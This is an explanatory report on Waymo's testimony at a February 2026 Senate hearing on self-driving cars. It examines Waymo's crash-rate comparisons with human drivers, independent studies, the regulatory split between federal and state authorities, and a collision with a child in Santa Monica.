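# Waymo at the February 2026 Senate hearing on self-driving cars: its safety record and its overseas remote assistants

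## The hearing, the witnesses and the rules then in force

On February 4, 2026, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a hearing on self-driving cars. Executives from Waymo and Tesla came to defend the safety of their robotaxis, computer-driven cars that carry paying passengers. Waymo started inside Google in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. At the time of the hearing, Waymo ran the largest robotaxi service in the country, and Tesla, the electric car maker, had begun a much smaller one. Federal agencies were investigating Waymo, whose cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and struck a child in Santa Monica, California.

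Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the committee. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, is its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. Cruz titled the hearing "Hit the Road, Mac: The Future of Self-Driving Cars". In the official notice, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), he blamed "a confusing mix of federal and state laws" for holding back the technology. Congress was due to renew the surface transportation law, which funds roads and transit for several years at a time, and Cruz wanted the renewal to include national rules for self-driving cars.

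Three of the four witnesses spoke for the industry. Mauricio Peña is Waymo's chief safety officer, and Lars Moravy is Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering. Jeff Farrah runs the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the trade group for companies that build or use automated vehicles (AVs). The fourth witness, Bryant Walker Smith, teaches product liability and transportation law at the University of South Carolina. Smith said he believed strongly in the technology's potential, but he also made most of the sustained criticism heard from the witnesses.

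### How the session went

Cruz opened by arguing that doing nothing had itself become dangerous. In his prepared remarks, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*, he said that human error causes most crashes and that a patchwork of state laws was keeping safer vehicles off the road. Cantwell (2026), in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*, agreed that the federal government had a role but doubted that the transportation bill was the place for it. She also accused the Trump administration of gutting the agency that would have to enforce any new rules.

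The witnesses then spoke for five minutes each. Moravy said that federal vehicle rules were decades behind the technology. Peña presented Waymo's crash record, which he said was far better than that of human drivers, and asked for a national framework. Farrah offered the senators a "choice A", in which Congress acts and America leads, and a "choice B", in which Congress does not and China leads. According to the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026), Smith argued that there are no driverless cars, because the company that deploys the car is its driver, and that the public therefore needs some way of judging whether that company deserves trust. He wanted companies to explain what went wrong after a failure and to stop forcing injured people into private arbitration.

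The first real argument of the questioning was about arbitration. Cantwell said that Waymo's terms of service require riders to use binding arbitration instead of suing, and asked Peña whether he approved. Peña replied that this was outside his expertise. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, later returned to the issue and asked who would accept liability if a software error caused a crash. Moravy said that Tesla would, and Peña said the same of Waymo, but he again could not tell the committee whether the company would give up its arbitration clause. That leaves a large gap, because a company can accept liability in principle and still keep the dispute out of court, where, as Smith pointed out, other people might learn from it.

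The other disputes were shorter:

- Cruz asked about the school buses and the injured child, and Peña answered that software changes had improved the cars' behavior around buses and that in Santa Monica the car had braked sooner than an attentive person would have.
- Senator John Curtis of Utah worried about the recordings from some 29 cameras on every Waymo, which Peña said the company releases only under a valid legal order.
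- Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey asked whether hackers could take over a car, and both companies said that no outside connection reaches the controls.
- Moreno attacked Waymo for warning about China while preparing to use cars from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Geely.
- Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts pressed Peña about the people who advise Waymo's cars from a distance, some of whom turned out to work in the Philippines.
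- Markey also told Moravy that the name "Full Self-Driving" misleads Tesla's customers.
- Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois objected that wheelchair users still could not take a driverless Waymo, and Peña could give no date for when they might.
- Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania asked what would become of truck drivers, and Farrah said that anyone driving a truck today would be able to retire as a truck driver.

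The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing* reports that members of both parties broadly favored federal legislation but disagreed about whether to include it in the transportation bill. The committee heard testimony that day but held no votes.

### What counts as driving

Much of the confusion at the hearing came from using one name for two kinds of car. The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering society whose definitions both regulators and companies have adopted. It starts from the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road. Choosing a destination is not part of the task, so a passenger who types an address into an app is not driving. It is easy to forget that watching the road is part of the task, because a car that steers and brakes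 by itself looks very much as if it is driving.

SAE then sorts vehicles into six levels according to who does which part of the work.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person, with continuous help on one of the two | Person | Person |
| 2 | System, under supervision | Person | Person |
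| 3 | System, within limits | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, within limits | System | System |
| 5 | System, anywhere a person could drive | System | System |

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole dynamic driving task, which only systems at Level 3 and above do. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. The "limits" in the table are the operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to work. A robotaxi's domain might include one city's surface streets but not its freeways, or it might exclude snow. Inside its domain, a Level 4 system has to operate without a human ready to take over. If it cannot continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop such as parking at the roadside.

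The levels describe how driving is divided between a human and the automated driving system, not how well the system drives. A Level 4 car can still receive help from people outside it. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends information or advice while the system keeps driving. If that person performs some or all of the driving task, it is remote driving. Waymo's position on its remote workers depends on this distinction.

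Waymo's service is Level 4. Nobody sits behind the wheel, and passengers have no duty to supervise the car. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, the features on privately owned Teslas, are Level 2. The car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the owner must supervise throughout and remains the driver. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico quoted Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal vehicle safety agency, as saying that someone who has a few cocktails and puts such a car in hands-free mode is a drunk driver. Moravy told Markey that Tesla's robotaxis, by contrast, are Level 4 vehicles with a restricted domain.

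Both leaders of the committee used evidence about driver-assistance systems to discuss driverless cars, without noting the difference. Cantwell cited a 2024 federal report that linked Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal, to show the danger of testing on public roads. Cruz cited the insurer Lemonade, which charges less for cars using Full Self-Driving, to show that automation reduces risk. A person is supposed to supervise both systems, so neither example is direct evidence about cars with no one in the driver's seat.

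### Who regulates what

Federal vehicle safety law dates from 1966 and covers the vehicle itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set equipment and performance requirements for features such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet these standards. Unlike officials in Europe, US federal officials do not approve a model before it goes on sale.

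None of the standards tests how well an automated driving system drives. During the questioning, Cruz complained that NHTSA had no unique safety standard for AVs. Waymo could therefore take an ordinary car that met the rules, with its steering wheel and pedals in place, fit its own system at a plant in Mesa, Arizona, and put the car on the road without the federal government assessing how well it drove.

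NHTSA uses its powers after vehicles are on the road. Under a standing order, companies must report crashes that involve an automated driving system, including any with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment. Waymo uses these reports in its published safety comparisons. NHTSA can open an investigation, demand data and, if it finds a safety defect, order a recall, though companies usually file the recall themselves first. A robotaxi recall can be a software update, so it may be less disruptive than the word suggests.

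In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. A software defect can affect the whole fleet because every car runs the same software.

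How well NHTSA can use these powers was in dispute. Cantwell said the agency had lost a quarter of its employees, its automation office had at one point shrunk to four people, and it had opened 41 percent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. Smith told her that the automated driving office could fit in a McDonald's. NHTSA had no witness at the hearing to respond.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency best known for investigating plane crashes. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, which companies and other agencies may decline to make. It cannot order a recall, fine a company or take a car off the road. Its investigations can still embarrass a company badly, and they often produce the fullest public account of what happened.

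States regulate the driver, and the federal government regulates the vehicle. States issue licenses, write traffic laws, set insurance requirements and decide who pays after a crash. This division made sense for a century because the driver was separate from the vehicle. In a robotaxi the vehicle is also the driver, so both levels of government can claim authority over it.

State laws vary widely. Farrah counted 26 states with laws that permit deployment. Cruz contrasted Texas, Arizona and California, where companies can run driverless cars commercially, with New York, Massachusetts and Vermont, where a driver must be present. California's requirements are the most demanding. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, its Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger service, and companies must submit operating data that Florida and Michigan do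 not require.

A state that issues a permit can withdraw it, a power NHTSA lacks. On November 5, 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this authority ends at the state line; Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets voluntarily. Smith had warned the committee in February that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could keep states from getting unsafe vehicles off the road, and the California order is a fair example of the power he worried they would lose.

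### Waymo's size, then and now

In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) told the committee that Waymo served six metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. It gave more than 400,000 rides a week, had passed 20 million trips by the end of 2025, and had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. He wrote that Waymo was the only company in the world offering Level 4 trips to the public at scale. When he spoke, he said "in the United States" instead, which is the safer claim because his testimony put Chinese fleets next in size after Waymo's.

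By November 2026, Waymo was reporting more than half a million rides a week, according to Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. The number of places it served had grown faster than the number of rides, though sources disagree on the count. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported 14 cities in September. Two months later, Potter reported 15 metropolitan areas, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported 13. The counts probably differ because Waymo opens each city in stages. In late October, according to Waymo's blog, the Las Vegas service covered 24 square miles and was still admitting riders gradually, so sources could differ on whether to count it as open.

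Most of Waymo's business remained in California. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analyzed figures from the state's Public Utilities Commission that show 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That is around 70 percent of the half a million weekly rides nationally, which helps explain why a permit decision in Sacramento matters so much to the company. Hubbard also found that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles in the state without a passenger.

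Mileage matters most for judging safety, because crash rates are crashes divided by miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its figures for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta add up to that total, so Miami and the newer cities appear to be missing. The true distance must be somewhat higher, and Waymo's published safety record describes the places where its cars have been driving longest.

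## What "safer than a human driver" means

In his written testimony, Peña (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers covering the same distance. He wrote that Waymo's cars had 10 times fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, 12 times fewer injury crashes involving a pedestrian, 5 times fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and 5 times fewer crashes with any injury. "Ten times fewer" here means one-tenth as many, so the reductions are 90%, about 92%, 80% and 80%, respectively.

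Peña added that the comparison held for the same cities, road types and conditions. Waymo's method cannot support the claim about conditions, because its figures for human mileage are annual averages. It cannot, for example, compare its cars' night driving with human night driving.

Peña's testimony cited nearly 200 million miles, but Waymo's February letter to Senator Markey ties the serious-injury figure to only the first 127 million. That was the latest total available, since the company's most recent data ran only through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). More than a third of the miles Peña mentioned were therefore not yet in the comparison. They turned out to be no worse than the rest, but nobody at the hearing could have known that from the figures he gave.

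### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo's researchers developed the method in a series of peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) applied it to the first 7.1 million driverless miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The company now updates the calculation every quarter on a web page where anyone can download the underlying data.

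The first step is to count Waymo's crashes, using the reports it must file with NHTSA. Many are very minor. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of those Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. People rarely call the police about such minor collisions, so comparing all reported crashes would be unfair to Waymo. The company instead focuses on crashes with a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. For the last group, it requests the police report and counts the crash if the officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

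Waymo then divides each count by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The human figure has to use the same unit, crashed vehicles per mile. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a Waymo and a human driver usually adds only one vehicle to Waymo's count. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That comes to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the human rate for crashes, rather than crashed vehicles, makes the company look much worse than it should.

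The human benchmark comes from state police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, because busy downtown streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. It divides the map into small cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by its own mileage there.

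Another correction accounts for crashes that are never reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, which leaves 68 of every 100 on record, so the recorded number has to be raised by about 47 percent to reach the true one. Waymo makes this adjustment for crashes with any injury. It makes none for airbag or serious-injury crashes because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported, so its results for those outcomes are probably slightly too modest.

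In the latest figures, Waymo had about 183 any-injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. The human benchmark is 3.77 per million, so average drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. Waymo had 841 fewer, which is 82 percent of 1,024.

Waymo accounts for chance in its crash counts with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. It treats crashes as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady rate. For a count of 183, the range is roughly 157 to 212, which would put the reduction between 79 and 85 percent. The choice of benchmark affects the result more than chance does. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the number of crashes expected of human drivers would fall to about 700 and the reduction to 74 percent.

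### What changed after the hearing

Waymo has updated its results three times since Peña testified.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Serious injury or worse | Airbag deployment | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (Peña's figures) | 127 million | 90% fewer | 80% fewer | 80% fewer |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
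| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The results for airbags and injuries of any kind have barely changed while the mileage has more than doubled. The serious-injury result has improved with each update. Waymo reported a 92 percent reduction in the first update after the hearing, and Waymo (2026) raised the figure to 94 percent on June 24. When the next update brought it to 95 percent, Waymo described the result as "20x fewer" serious crashes.

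The change from 10 times fewer serious crashes to 20 times fewer in nine months doesn't show that the cars became twice as safe, because the counts are too small. The June figures imply three serious crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Earlier percentages also fit a count of about three, so it was mostly the number of miles that changed. Two more serious crashes would bring the latest reduction back to 91 percent. The 95 percent range for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. Peña's figure and the new one are both well inside that range.

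The newest serious-injury count is the most likely to change, because Waymo marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get a police report in time. A possible example is in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, which reproduces a federal report from June 2026. A Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, in the Phoenix area, when a fast-moving SUV hit it from behind. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to the hospital with serious injuries. Whether Waymo counts this as a serious crash depends on how the police classified those injuries.

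Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes are now 93 percent below the benchmark, with seven where human drivers would have had 93. The reductions vary by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. It had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, against an expected 169. These rear-end crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

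### The insurance study

Researchers can use insurance claims to compare drivers without relying on police records. Peña cited a study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. It covered 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin and counted third-party liability claims, in which someone else seeks payment for damage or injury. The researchers compared Waymo's claims per mile with those of human-driven vehicles, using claims histories matched by zip code. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles used the same general approach.

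Property damage claims were 88 percent lower for Waymo than for drivers overall, and bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, reports reductions of 86 and 90 percent in a tougher comparison with recent cars (model years 2018 to 2021) that have modern driver-assistance features such as automatic braking. Peña mentioned cars with driver assistance but gave only the 88 and 92 percent figures, which come from the comparison with all drivers and are only two percentage points higher.

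Claims have an advantage over crash counts because they partly reflect who was responsible. People don't usually seek money from a driver they think did nothing wrong. But Waymo published the study itself, and four of the six authors had also written Waymo's paper on its first 7.1 million miles, so this was hardly an outside audit. The claims data also cover less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

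### What outsiders found

The best independent check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by auto insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used the same federal crash reports as Waymo but removed trivial crashes from the robotaxi side of the comparison, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human side.

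They read the written account of each crash from July 2021 through December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the company name on the car and any damage to expensive sensors. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies, 159 met that standard, including the "maybe" cases. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of them, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

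This is lower than Waymo's headline figure mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For crashes with a known injury, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's. Seven of the Waymo crashes had an unknown level of injury. If all seven hurt someone, the reduction would still be about 72 percent.

Judging whether somebody would have called the police is subjective, so the researchers checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal data. Reassuringly, these signs appeared in 68 percent of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the rest. Eric Teoh said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that it was fair to say Waymos have "lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate".

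So company authorship is a weaker objection than it was at the time of the hearing, but it still has some force. Waymo is the only source for how far its cars have driven, and no federal rule requires it to publish the number. If the mileage were wrong, the IIHS result would be too. Waymo also writes the crash accounts that outsiders have to read.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found evidence that such accounts can mislead. Jang had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify crashes from the descriptions that the companies submitted. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party. The model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. Human readers may do better, but the result is a good reason to use the recorded points of contact where they exist.

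Jang's own analysis requires no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers. It therefore cannot show who crashes more often. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, about four-fifths of which involved Waymo, than of human drivers' crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share, but that result is less certain because it depends more on how the text was interpreted by the model. Both findings are consistent with the large reductions in single-vehicle and intersection crashes that Waymo reports.

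Both independent analyses compare crashes only through 2024, and the IIHS analysis covers less than a fifth as many miles as Waymo's latest release.

### Which human drivers?

The average human driver benchmark includes careful drivers as well as those who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog (2026) called this standard "way too low". Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring the effect of its cars, because those are the drivers now on the road. It also says that nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, which would be needed to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

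Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but they caution that crashing less often than people do does not make a robotaxi "safe". Still, the gap is large enough that careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average to match Waymo's. The Swiss Re comparison with newer cars also suggests that the older vehicles in the human fleet explain little of the difference.

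Professional drivers are another sensible benchmark, and an early comparison with them was less favorable to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found 14.1 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymos in San Francisco and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. The study covered less than a million Waymo miles, or about 14 crashes, and included minor collisions that a company has to report but an Uber driver might not. It is very weak evidence about injuries, but it shows that Waymo's advantage can be much smaller when the benchmark changes and minor collisions are counted.

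Geography may matter even more. The table compares the rates Waymo uses for human drivers' injury crashes with those in the IIHS study. The middle column excludes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes because IIHS did not make one.

| City | Waymo's benchmark, per million miles | Without the correction | Benchmark of Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
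| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks are nearly the same. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high as IIHS's even without the correction, probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets where its cars drive. This would also explain why San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city in Waymo's figures (90 percent) but one of the smallest reductions in police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study (35 percent).

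Waymo's choice is better in principle, because its cars worked mostly in the dense city during the years IIHS examined. But the 90 percent figure depends heavily on that choice. Comparing Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark of 1.28 gives a reduction of only about half. Waymo still comes out ahead, even though this comparison is unfair to it because it includes Waymo's minor injury reports and leaves out many for human drivers.

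### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive with no one inside who could be injured. In the IIHS sample, the Waymo was empty in 31 of 64 crashes. Of those 31, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of the crashes with someone in the Waymo.

Jang estimated how much this matters once a crash has happened. About 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent of similar human crashes. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44 percent. Empty cars therefore explained about 42 percent of the gap. (Cars with passengers may also take different routes at different times, so the estimate is rough.)

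Jang's 42 percent figure measures how bad the crashes are, not how often they happen, so it doesn't mean that 42 percent of Waymo's safety advantage is an illusion. Waymo's best answer is that crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82 percent, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Exposing fewer people to crashes is a benefit too, provided that the empty driving doesn't add too much traffic.

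As a rough test of that condition, if half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty, which is roughly the share in California, Waymo would drive two miles for each mile of passenger travel. Its injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile would double to about 1.35 per million, still 64 percent below the human benchmark. The comparison would be less favorable if many passengers would otherwise have taken a train or walked, because the robotaxi would then be adding driving instead of replacing it.

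### Whose fault?

All of Waymo's figures count crashes regardless of blame. The Scottsdale collision would count the same as one in which a Waymo ran into somebody. Waymo reasonably answers that fault is a legal question and that the human benchmark doesn't account for it either. Its critics can fairly reply that a passenger or a regulator would like to know how often the car makes the mistake.

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo 13 times. That was 40 percent below the rate for human-driven vehicles, but there were too few crashes to rule out chance.

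One worry about robotaxis is that they brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind. Neither Waymo nor IIHS found that Waymos are in more rear-end crashes than human drivers, as they would be if this were a large problem. Using the recorded points of contact, Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle in about 12 cases for every 100 in which they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. Leaving out Waymo's crashes hardly changed the ratio for driverless cars but made the estimate much less certain.

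Waymo leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and the two cars behind it swerved into each other, neither Waymo's count nor the human benchmark would treat the driver in front as involved. None of these comparisons can therefore show whether robotaxis cause more of these crashes than people do.

### Old software and slow streets

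Waymo pools every driverless mile since the service began, across several generations of software and hardware, but someone getting into a car today wants to know how safe the current version is. Waymo replies that smaller samples would be less reliable and that researchers routinely combine different vehicle models when they study features such as automatic braking.

Much of the mileage comes from newer software. Roughly 100 million of the 271 million miles were added to the data in the first half of 2026, and the reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82 percent. A serious overall decline in the driving would probably have lowered that figure. The average could still easily hide a fault that appears only in an unusual situation, which is one reason to examine individual incidents as well as crash rates.

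The comparison also applies only to certain roads. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have objected that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo partly addresses this by using human crashes from the same areas, but no adjustment can show how the cars would perform in places where they have not driven. Its benchmark covers only surface streets, so the 82 percent figure does not apply to the freeway driving that California stopped in November 2026. Teoh and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over to new cities or other companies.

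### Deaths

Peña told the committee that road crashes kill 40,000 Americans a year. None of his four numbers covered deaths separately, and Waymo still does not publish a separate figure for them. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result. It includes deaths in the category "serious injury or worse".

Human drivers' rate of 40,000 deaths over 3.2 trillion miles is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, we should expect about 3.4 deaths over 271 million miles, and about 2.5 over the nearly 200 million miles Waymo had driven by the hearing.

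The national rate includes rural highways, so the IIHS data are a closer match. They show 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in Waymo's urban areas. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. This number is higher partly because it counts vehicles, as Waymo's other benchmarks do, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice.

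Waymo had three serious crashes, so at most three of its crashes were fatal, not counting any still waiting for a police report. For each possible number of fatal crashes, the next table gives the 95 percent range for Waymo's fatal crash rate as a percentage of human drivers' rate.

| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Share of the six expected | 95% range for Waymo's rate, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
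| 0 | 0% | 0% to 62% |
| 1 | 17% | 0.4% to 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 4% to 121% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% to 147% |

If the count were zero or one, Waymo's rate would be lower than that of human drivers by a statistically significant margin, but with two or three, the data could not rule out a rate as high as that of human drivers or somewhat higher.

Even this may be too generous to Waymo, because six is probably too many fatal crashes to expect. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Slow crashes kill fewer people, and the human data also include motorcycles and trucks. If the fair number to expect were four, a single fatal crash would be enough to leave the question open.

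A record with no deaths can also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving automated vehicles in the federal data through 2024. Human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Waymo had driven by then, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

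Waymo has tried to make up for the shortage of miles with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver in turn with the Waymo Driver. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash, particularly those caused by drunk or speeding drivers, but they cannot show whether the cars will cause deaths in ways that human drivers don't.

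Only more driving can show whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. If their rate is half the human rate, they will need to drive around 725 million miles before a typical result would be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. At the pace of early 2026, they would reach that distance in the second half of 2028.

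## The child struck in Santa Monica: when is a crash avoidable?

Twelve days before the hearing, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school, and senators asked about the crash. Crash rates over millions of miles can't show whether a driver could have avoided a particular crash. Waymo says its car did better than an attentive person would have. Federal investigators are asking whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously, which could be true even if Waymo is right.

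### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest public account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 a.m. on Friday, January 23, 2026, a driverless Jaguar I-Pace let out a passenger at the stop sign on Pearl Street in front of the school. The empty car then turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. The sky was clear and the road was dry.

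Five vehicles were lined up in the opposite lane at the Pearl Street stop sign. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She moved toward the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a very large SUV that stood between her and the approaching Waymo. The Waymo, traveling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had already crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

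Waymo's blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed, so for now the 6 mph figure comes only from Waymo.

The car stopped in its lane almost at once. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the curb, where it waited for the police. Regulators have a particular reason to care about what a robotaxi does after hitting someone. In October 2023 one from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the Waymo car made a similar mistake.

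The official accounts differ on why the vehicles near the child were stopped. In the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA (2026) wrote that the child ran from behind a "double parked SUV", and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB, which wrote five weeks later and had the video, described a queue at a stop sign. The NTSB's account is probably more accurate, but either way, a line of tall vehicles hid part of the street while parents dropped off their children.

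The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph speed limit, about 40 feet past the end of an adjoining school zone with a 15 mph limit. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds.

Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. This matters more for deciding who was at fault than for deciding what a good driver would have done, since children running into the road are the main reason school zones exist.

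### Waymo's attentive driver

In the same blog post, Waymo wrote that its "peer-reviewed model" predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The post doesn't name the model, but the description fits one that Waymo calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses it to test software before putting it on the road. The model represents a sober driver who is already looking toward the danger when it appears. Real people sometimes look away to adjust a control or reach for something, and the researchers accept that no human driver performs at this level all the time.

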